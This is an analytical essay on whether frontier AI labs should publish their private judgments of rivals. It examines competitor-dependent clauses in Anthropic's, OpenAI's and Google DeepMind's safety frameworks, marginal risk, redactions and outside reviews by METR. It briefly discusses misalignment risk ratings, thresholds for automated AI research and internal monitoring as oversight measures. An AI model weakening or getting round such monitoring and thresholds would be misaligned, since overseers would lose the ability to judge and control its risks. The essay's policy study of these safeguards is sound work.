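# Disclosure and verification of AI labs' private assessments of rival developers

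## What labs judge about their rivals, and which safety decisions depend on it

A few companies ("labs"), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete closely, and each judges how strong a rival's next model will be, how well the rival protects it, and what the rival plans to do with it. The labs also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how they test models for severe risks and what they will do if a test finds something dangerous. Several of these frameworks contain provisions that depend on the position of competitors. For example, one requires a lab to delay only while it is ahead, and another lets a lab relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable model without one.

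Provisions like these give practical weight to judgments that outsiders rarely see. A lab can base its view of a competitor on released products, benchmark scores, job moves, customers' remarks or rumour, and it seldom has to tell anyone what it concluded. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether labs should keep these judgments confidential, publish them, or show them only to independent reviewers or governments. The choice matters more if many safety decisions depend on a lab's view of a rival.

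### Capabilities, safeguards and intentions

A rival assessment is a lab's internal judgment of a competitor's capabilities, safeguards or intentions. Labs mostly keep these judgments private, but a few have appeared in public statements, and those give some idea of the rest.

Labs usually judge a competitor's capabilities by estimating how many months will pass before it has a model as good as their own. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months. The relevant model may be one that a lab uses internally but has not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August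 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than the best model it offered to outside users. A competitor that had judged Anthropic by its products that July would have slightly underestimated it.

Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without any filters). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote in that report, one of its periodic analyses of its models' dangers, that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from state attackers using unknown software flaws.

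Judgments about intentions concern what a competitor will do next, such as whether it will train a larger model, hold back a release, or keep a promise to slow down. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the safety framework in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic imagines one developer pausing to put protections in place while others press on without strong ones. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It names no competitor there, but this is still a forecast of how competitors would behave, and much of the policy's structure follows from it. More specific judgments arise all the time. When OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios noted, its competitors had good reason to ask how long the restraint would last.

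A single provision can require several of these judgments. For example, whether a rival "will soon develop" a model depends on whether it can build the model and whether it intends to.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives two fairly uncontroversial baselines: a world in which an attacker has no AI model, and one in which the attacker has only the models of 2023. Anthropic uses the 2023 baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would have to recruit if it had, for example, only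 the best models of 2023.

The relevant baseline for rival assessments is whatever competitors have built by now. According to GovAI, six companies indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

A model's marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model with poor filters would raise the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.0%. Measured against a world without such models, its marginal risk is 0.9 percentage points. Now suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with equally poor filters, and that anyone who wants to misuse such a model needs only one. The chance is already 1.0%, and the new model leaves it about the same, so its marginal risk is close to zero even though the model itself hasn't changed. The rival can get the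 same result by including the first company's model in its own baseline. Each company then finds its own contribution negligible, while the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1.0%.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. On paper, that promise addresses the problem in the example, because a reader would see the 1.0% as well as the zero.

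### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios. Two apply only when a "highly capable" model is involved, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, with automated research a plausible cause of much of the doubling and even greater acceleration likely to follow.

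Doubling the rate means getting two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic's duty is heaviest in the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", where it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry, that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay ends early if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

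The required argument is demanding. For models at this level, Anthropic recommends a strong case that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, not even a team backed by a top-tier state. The case must cover malicious insiders with the fullest access, and the precautions must bind even the chief executive. It must also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic expects this to take security of roughly RAND SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND for protecting model weights. By its own account, Anthropic was not securing its weights against state attackers in August 2026. Had the lead scenario applied then, the delay might well have been long, so a lot of money would have depended on whether it applied.

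Under "Competitors have strong safety measures", Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk contained. Anthropic must then meet or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as best it can determine, and delay until it can do so.

"General upleveling" applies to individual measures, and Anthropic does not tie it to highly capable models. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's misuse filter stops far more attacks than its own, and could match that filter at comparable or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so. It does not have to delay any model in the meantime.

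### What doubt does to the duty to delay

In the lead scenario, uncertainty relieves Anthropic of its duty to delay, whereas safety rules commonly require more caution when knowledge is limited. The duty starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead. If Anthropic thought it 70% likely that no competitor was close, it would believe it had a lead but would hardly have clear evidence of one, so the duty would never start. Ending the duty takes less, because Anthropic only has to stop believing that it has a significant lead.

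Anthropic built the commitment this way because it sees a collective action problem. A careful developer that stops while others carry on may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. On that view, it is a serious error for a developer to pause because it wrongly believes it is ahead, and a high standard of evidence guards against this. The wording offers no comparable protection against the opposite error, releasing a dangerous model out of fear of a rival that was actually a year behind.

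Only evidence that rivals are far behind can bring Anthropic under the duty, so a company that wanted to avoid the duty would have a reason not to look for that evidence. Nothing suggests that Anthropic behaves this way, and it has other reasons to watch its competitors, but Appendix A does not require it to investigate them.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also says that it may take cautionary action in other circumstances, and that it would strongly consider a pause even where Appendix A does not call for one. Anthropic is therefore free to resolve doubt in favour of caution, but is not obliged to.

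Uncertainty about competitors' safeguards is just as decisive. Anthropic needs strong evidence about all the competitors at the relevant level, so a single company whose protections outsiders cannot assess is enough to keep the parity duty from applying. Neither duty to delay covers the wide range of cases in which a rival is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it wrote this version of the policy for that situation.

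### One model, two estimates

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in March and concludes that the model is highly capable. The company cannot yet argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, and its staff expect the remaining work on weight security and internal monitoring to take five months. Anthropic knows little about the safeguards of the only competitor that matters, which rules out the parity duty.

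If Anthropic has clear evidence that the competitor is twelve months behind, the lead scenario applies and the company must wait. If the work goes to plan, the model comes out in August, with the competitor still seven months away. If Anthropic instead judges the competitor to be three months behind, it expects an equivalent model in June, which most people would call soon. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, and Appendix A does not prevent a release in March. The model, its dangers and its unfinished safeguards are the same in both cases.

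Anthropic's analysts might also report that the competitor is three to twelve months behind. A range that wide is hardly clear evidence, so the company is as free to release as it would be if the rival were three months behind.

Waiting also uses up the lead. If the five months of work turn into ten, the twelve-month lead will have shrunk to two by the following January, and the duty may lapse before the work is finished. A single new estimate could end the duty sooner, for example if Anthropic learned in May that the competitor would have its model in July. Appendix A does not define "soon" or "significant lead", so Anthropic decides at what point between three months and twelve the answer changes.

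### When a judgment of rivals has to appear in a Risk Report

Appendix A itself does not require Anthropic to announce that a scenario applies, to give its evidence, or to disclose that it considered the question and found the evidence too weak. A reader of the policy who saw the March release in the example could not tell from Appendix A whether Anthropic had put the competitor at three months, put it at twelve, or made no specific estimate.

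The judgment may also have to appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports. In section 3.3 of the policy, Anthropic commits to including a "competitive landscape analysis" if it has determined that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry and it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. The analysis must set out what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models, and its risk mitigations, compare with those of relevant competitors. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison entered its assessment of risk, address any benefits of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

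A decision can depend on an assessment of a rival and still fall outside these conditions. In the three-month case, Anthropic might argue that its model's absolute risk is moderate and that it has no duty to delay because it has no clear lead. Whether the duty applied would depend on Anthropic's view of its competitor, but Section 3.3 would not call for a landscape analysis, because Anthropic would not have judged the industry's absolute risk to be high.

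The reporting schedule also limits what the public learns and when. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic owes an individual analysis of some models sooner. For instance, it owes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. It does not extend the landscape analysis to these shorter documents. The public version of any Risk Report may also be redacted.

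At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then pass it to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of trustees outside the company's management who help choose the Board. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a slightly higher bar than the one for a landscape analysis, where an argument that rests "partly" on marginal risk can be enough. The Board and the Trust get no separate vote on whether Anthropic has a lead, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

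### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3.4, came out on 14 August 2026 and covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic rated the most serious risks low. It raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

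The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewed the report section by section and welcomed its coverage of both absolute risk and the marginal risk given that everyone else exists. Anthropic rated the absolute risk of its own models as low, so it had little need to justify going ahead by arguing that rivals' models are just as bad. Those ratings also make it unlikely that Anthropic had found the risk from "systems such as ours" to be high across the industry, so on the ordinary reading of section 3.3 it probably had no duty to include a competitive landscape analysis. thezvi describes no such analysis in the report, which supports this conclusion, though a second-hand account cannot confirm it.

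Besides the claim about weight security, Anthropic discusses how its work speeds up other developers: they train models on Claude's outputs without permission, they use Claude in their own AI development, Anthropic's research spreads, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. In another section, Anthropic defends the benefits of operating at the frontier and concludes that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. These passages cover Anthropic's effect on its rivals but not how far behind it believes they are, which the lead scenario would require.

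That scenario had not yet arisen. Anthropic said in the report that its models could not fully substitute for its researchers. thezvi cites an internal test in which models try to find the root cause of past technical problems at the company. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic associates full substitution with a score of about 85%. That gap is not large compared with recent progress.

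### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its own safeguard requirements in an area of dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a system with such capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

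Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its mitigations to the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too, but set no standard of evidence for deciding whether they had.

| Clause | What the lab must establish | What follows | If the evidence is unclear | Duty in the clause to tell the public |
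|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has contained the risk or lost the lead | No duty to delay | None |
| Anthropic, rivals with strong measures | Strong evidence about every rival at that level | Delay until it matches them | No duty to delay | None |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | Strong evidence of one better and affordable measure | Significant effort to match it | No duty to match it | None |
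| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Permission to lower safeguards | Safeguards stay | Acknowledge the change and support the claim |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Nothing specific | Possible non-adoption of mitigations | Open | None |

OpenAI needs proof about a rival before it may loosen its safeguards, whereas Anthropic needs proof about its rivals before it has a duty to delay. Without that proof, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic has no duty to delay. A competitor three months behind would rule out the lead scenario at Anthropic but change nothing at OpenAI, because a system that does not exist yet cannot meet the clause's test.

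The labs also have to judge different things. OpenAI has to assess an existing system and the protections around it. Google DeepMind has to look mainly at other companies' safeguards. Anthropic's most consequential commitment depends on a forecast of what competitors will build, and that forecast has to draw more on private plans and unreleased models than the other judgments do.

### How Anthropic's clause changed between 2023 and 2026

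In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy allowed for competitors' behavior only as an emergency exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it would have consulted government authorities and made its case in public as far as possible.

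In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader exception, in a footnote to version 2.0. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If it used the exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge that overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted the same kind of marginal risk reasoning half a year later. Anthropic's main commitment did not change, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

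Anthropic introduced Appendix A in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now explains the rewrite by contrasting it with the older policy, under which it says it would have reduced absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. That description fits the main text of the older versions better than it fits the 2024 footnote. The larger change was to what happens when Anthropic is unsure about a rival. Before February 2026, Anthropic had a standing duty to pause that a judgment about a rival could lift, so the duty remained if Anthropic was unsure. Since then, it has had firm duties to delay only in the circumstances that Appendix A describes, and these duties don't arise if it is unsure.

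Critics took this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The charge accurately describes the policy's text. Anthropic's defence is that such commitments could make the world less safe. Whether that is right depends largely on how rivals would respond to a pause, and predicting their response requires a judgment about their intentions.

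Later versions kept the scheme but changed the provisions around it. In April 2026, after readers had asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. The threshold for automated research, which decides when a model is highly capable, has changed twice. In April Anthropic specified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, not to the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate holds steady or falls because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. Still, the July change moves the point at which Appendix A begins to bind. thezvi expects labs to alter a threshold, or find some other way around it, when a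 model crosses it in a way that seems harmless to them.

The appendix came closer to use in November 2026. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing. If that part was the threshold for automated research, an Anthropic model now counts as highly capable, and whether the company must delay depends on what it believes about its competitors.

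Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release, but the more detailed accounts agree that the delay applied to pre-training. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. He also argued that six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that none would soon catch up, so it seems to have chosen to pause rather than been obliged to as the company in the lead.

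## The case for keeping assessments of rivals confidential

The argument for confidentiality is that a lab that publishes its assessments of rivals will make worse ones, and that the industry may become less safe. A lab that must judge how close its competitors are before it delays a model needs analysts who can keep their sources, change their minds and write down uncomfortable guesses. Publication makes all of that harder, and it gives competitors information they may act on badly.

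### What Anthropic can redact

Anthropic promises in section 3.5 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to keep redactions in its public Risk Reports to a minimum, and gives four grounds for making them. It can redact to comply with legal obligations, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. It can also redact to protect intellectual property, which it takes to include trade secrets and "other confidential business information", to withhold information that someone could exploit to cause harm, and to protect individuals' privacy. It says its reasons are not limited to these.

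None of the grounds for redaction mentions competitors, but each could cover part of a rival assessment. An estimate of when a competitor will finish its next model would ordinarily count as confidential business information. If the estimate relies on something a customer shared under a confidentiality agreement, the contract ground also applies. The public safety ground could cover a description of a weakness in a competitor's misuse filters, since it could help attackers, and the privacy ground could protect a recruit who described a former employer's plans. Anthropic could therefore redact much of a competitive landscape analysis, the one part of a Risk Report where it may have to compare itself with its rivals.

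Anthropic must disclose that each redaction in a Risk Report exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly, though often only at a very high level. A reader would at least know that something was missing. But if Anthropic never puts a judgment about a rival in the report, it has no redaction to disclose.

Anthropic also limits which employees can read its full Risk Reports. Until July 2026, it had to share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff. Under version 3.4, it guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information may be material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grows. In October 2024, it was already planning several clearance levels and internal compartments to limit the damage from attacks and insiders.

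The reasoning behind Anthropic's July change applies well to assessments of rivals, though Anthropic did not single them out. An employee who reads such an assessment may later work for the competitor it describes. If a judgment is too sensitive to share with most of a lab's own staff, the case for keeping it from the public is even stronger. However, Anthropic relies on employees who have read the unredacted report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and it now guarantees fewer employees access to that report.

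### Exposing sources

Suppose a lab announces that a rival will finish training its next model in June, and only thirty people at the rival and its suppliers know that date. The rival now has a short list of people who might have leaked it. It may tighten its contracts, warn its staff or stop giving a customer early briefings. Even a wrong date is useful to the rival, because it shows that the real date has not leaked.

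If a lab loses its sources, its next estimate of its rivals will be worse, which matters for safety as well as for business. Anthropic, for example, would less often have the clear evidence that triggers its duty to delay in the lead scenario. Anthropic's policy does not make this argument, but the company says it redacts Risk Reports partly to protect details about organisations it works with, and some of those organisations could be sources.

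A lab can answer much of this objection by publishing its conclusion without the sources. A statement such as "We believe this competitor is less than six months behind us" could be based on a leak, a benchmark score or a guess, and the competitor would struggle to tell which. The objection is also weak when a judgment is based on released products, which anyone can test.

The drawback of confidentiality is that readers cannot evaluate a conclusion without seeing the evidence. In autumn 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on the company's own progress. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that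 the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) put it, the public has to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

METR was at least an outside body that had seen the evidence. If a lab published a conclusion about a competitor without the evidence, readers would have to trust the lab's word about a company it is trying to beat. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting, and a conclusion published this way would rely on it entirely.

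### A claimed lead has two ends

A lab that says how far behind a rival is also reveals its own progress. If the rival expects to finish a model in June and hears that it is three months behind, it can work out that the other lab had an equally good model in March, perhaps one never mentioned publicly. Anthropic would reveal even more by announcing that the lead scenario applies, because every competitor would learn that it has a highly capable model or is about to have one.

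Anthropic has defended secrecy about its own progress on related grounds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the redactions to METR's assessment. He wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk showing other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

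McCandlish's argument for secrecy about methods applies only in part to rival assessments, which would usually reveal a lab's position but not how it got there. Position alone may still matter. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Competitors can respond only to a lead they know about, so a company worried about this effect has a reason not to advertise its lead.

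However, labs already reveal a good deal about their own progress. Anthropic disclosed the existence of Model 2 before releasing it and let METR publish its estimate of the company's acceleration. So a statement about a rival might add little to what competitors can already infer.

A lab can also be vague. If it tells the rival in the example that the rival is three to nine months behind, the rival can place the lab's own model only between the previous September and March. Amodei's remark, reported by Mathur, that a few months separate leading American companies was vaguer still, because he named no company and did not say who was ahead. This vagueness protects Anthropic's position well, but a reader could not tell from the remark whether Anthropic put its gap with a particular competitor at three months or six, and Appendix A could depend on the difference.

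### A rival that learns it is behind

Publication could also lead a competitor to take less care. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of how this might happen when developers share the results of safety tests. Results shared before a release could alert competitors to a coming product, and they might then rush out their own and spend less time on safety. Tests for dangerous capabilities also tend to reflect a model's general ability, so a developer could learn from a rival's results that it was falling behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but it was not a statement of company policy.

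Shevlane and colleagues wrote about a developer's results on its own models. A published assessment of a rival could have the same effect more directly, because it would state the gap that a competitor would otherwise have to work out.

Disclosure is most dangerous when the leader is delaying a release, because it can reduce safety at both companies. Suppose Anthropic announces in March that its only serious competitor is twelve months behind, and that it will therefore spend five months finishing its safeguards before release. The competitor now knows how far behind it is and how long Anthropic plans to wait. Suppose it then cuts its safety testing and brings its model forward by six months, to September. By June, it would be only three months from having the same model, and Anthropic might no longer believe that it has a significant lead. In that case, Anthropic's duty to delay would lapse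 two months before its own safeguards are ready.

At worst, disclosing an assessment could prompt a competitor to rush. Shevlane and colleagues raised this concern without describing an instance of it, and in formal models of racing the effect depends on the assumptions. A competitor that tracks public benchmarks probably already has a fair idea of its position. Keeping assessments confidential is also risky, since a competitor that has to guess may assume the worst and rush anyway.

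As a remedy, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers concentrate on telling each other about alignment problems, meaning cases where a model does not behave as its developer intended. They would report a dangerous capability only when a model passed a threshold set high enough to avoid giving away detail, and would wait until deployment to share more. Labs that exchanged information privately would also have to consider competition law.

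The same approach would work for a public statement about rivals. Anthropic could wait until it had released a model and then say whether it had believed itself to be in the lead. Competitors could test the model themselves by then, so the statement would tell them little about Anthropic's position. But the public would learn of the judgment only after the release decision that depended on it.

A high threshold does not remove the problem entirely. Shevlane and colleagues cite a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They were discussing test results that might encourage new weapons programmes, but the point also applies here. Competitors would learn from an announcement that a lab has a model capable of automating AI research, even one without details, that the goal is within reach.

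### Taking back a mistake

A private estimate is easier to correct than a public one, because an analyst can simply send a new memo. Suppose a lab has announced that a rival is twelve months behind and then learns that the gap is two months. A correction would embarrass the lab, might unsettle its investors and would alert the rival that the lab had found something out. Managers would therefore have a reason to keep the old figure and any safety decision based on it. Even if the lab did publish a correction, a rival that had cut its safety testing because of the first announcement might not restore it.

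This argument is about incentives, and none of the four grounds Anthropic lists would cover a redaction made only to avoid embarrassment. A lab could address the problem by dating its estimates, giving them as ranges and revising them on a fixed schedule, so that readers expect them to change. Anthropic could do this in its regular Risk Reports.

Anthropic has shown that it can revise a sensitive public statement quickly, at least when the statement is about itself. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) followed one paragraph through three versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research. On 10 November, it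 said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic went from a general warning to a formal determination in fifteen days. The change made its view of competitors more important, because its duties to delay under Appendix A depend on that threshold.

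The comparison with a rival assessment is imperfect because a company amending its own prospectus corrects the record about itself, whereas a mistaken claim about a competitor could harm a company that had no part in making it. Corrections may also reach fewer people than the original claim. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who had read only the earlier filing could easily have missed it.

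### Writing for the public

The last argument for secrecy is that people write less candidly when they expect the public to read their work. An analyst with thin evidence that a competitor protects its model weights badly can say so in a private memo and put the probability at 40%. Lawyers would probably remove that sentence from a public document, and executives who relied on the same document to decide whether to delay would lose the information too.

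Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 offers some evidence on this, again about the company's own progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions' accounts of the pace of research. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

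The difference mattered because a doubling can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

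Anthropic was franker about its uncertainty in the private version, as supporters of secrecy would expect. Anthropic may have simplified the public text for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the prospect of publication made anyone less candid. The episode also counts against secrecy, because people who had only the public version got too low an estimate, and it took an outsider with access to the private version to point this out.

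A lab could keep its analysts' frank assessment confidential, for decision-makers only, and later publish a short statement of the conclusion. In September, for example, it might write, "In March we judged that at least one competitor would have a comparable model within six months." This would name no source or competitor and would reveal little about a model already on sale. But it would also leave out how confident the analysts had been. If they had put the chance at only 55%, the public statement would sound much surer than they were.

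## The case for publishing assessments of rivals

The main argument for publication is accountability. A lab that releases a risky model on the grounds that "others will do it anyway" is relying on its own assessment of its rivals, and it has a financial interest in what that assessment concludes. The release may add little danger if the assessment is right, but if it is wrong, the public bears the extra danger while the lab keeps the revenue. On this view, the public has a claim to see the assessment.

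The risk a lab expects to add by releasing a model can depend heavily on how sure it is that a rival will release a similar one. The model with poor filters discussed earlier raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.0%, but adds no risk if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. If the lab is 95% sure that a rival will, its own release adds an expected 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 percentage points. If it is only 70% sure, the figure is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 points, six times as much. A board might accept the first figure and refuse the second, but the lab could say "others will do it anyway" in either case.

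OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it promised to publicly acknowledge any safeguards it lowers because of a rival. The same reasoning would apply to every safety decision that depends on a competitor, including a decision not to delay.

### What others could do with the judgment

A rival that saw the assessment could correct it. If a lab writes that a rival doesn't screen its models for bioweapons questions, but the rival began doing so in the spring, the rival has the evidence and a strong reason to provide it.

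Outside criticism can already lead to changes in a published risk analysis. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then posted an updated review, anticipating that Anthropic would change the public text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. A rival reading an assessment of itself would also have information that ordinary readers lack.

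However, a rival has little reason to correct a mistake that makes it look stronger. If a lab says that a competitor is three months behind when the true gap is twelve, the error will please the competitor's investors and customers. The same mistake would free Anthropic from its duty to delay in the lead scenario. Correction by rivals should therefore work better for claims about weak safeguards than for claims about how close a rival is.

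Publishing these assessments would help governments learn when competition is driving risk. In an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, 1,400 employees of frontier labs wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A legislator could do more with a dated admission that a lab had dropped a five-month delay because of a competitor than with a general statement like that. Anthropic similarly hopes that publicising the gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry will raise awareness and lead to better policy.

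Governments can't get this information by watching product launches. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that publication would do little to make rivals race harder, a worry its author once shared with opponents of publication. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whether or not a lab announces its milestones, and expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This precedent is weaker for American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the project.

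Finally, anyone could score a published judgment later. Suppose a lab says on ten occasions that it is 70% sure a rival will have a comparable model by a given date. If the lab is well calibrated, about seven of the forecasts should come true. If the forecasts are also independent, the chance that three or fewer come true is only about 1%, so a score that low would suggest that the lab had been exaggerating how close its rivals were. In practice, forecasts about the same few companies are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker. It would also accumulate slowly, because at one forecast per Risk Report, Anthropic would need two and a half to five years to make ten.

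### Karnofsky on candour and on promising alone

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led development of Anthropic's new policy, gives his personal reasons for the February rewrite. He does not say whether labs should publish their assessments of rivals, but his arguments are relevant to that question.

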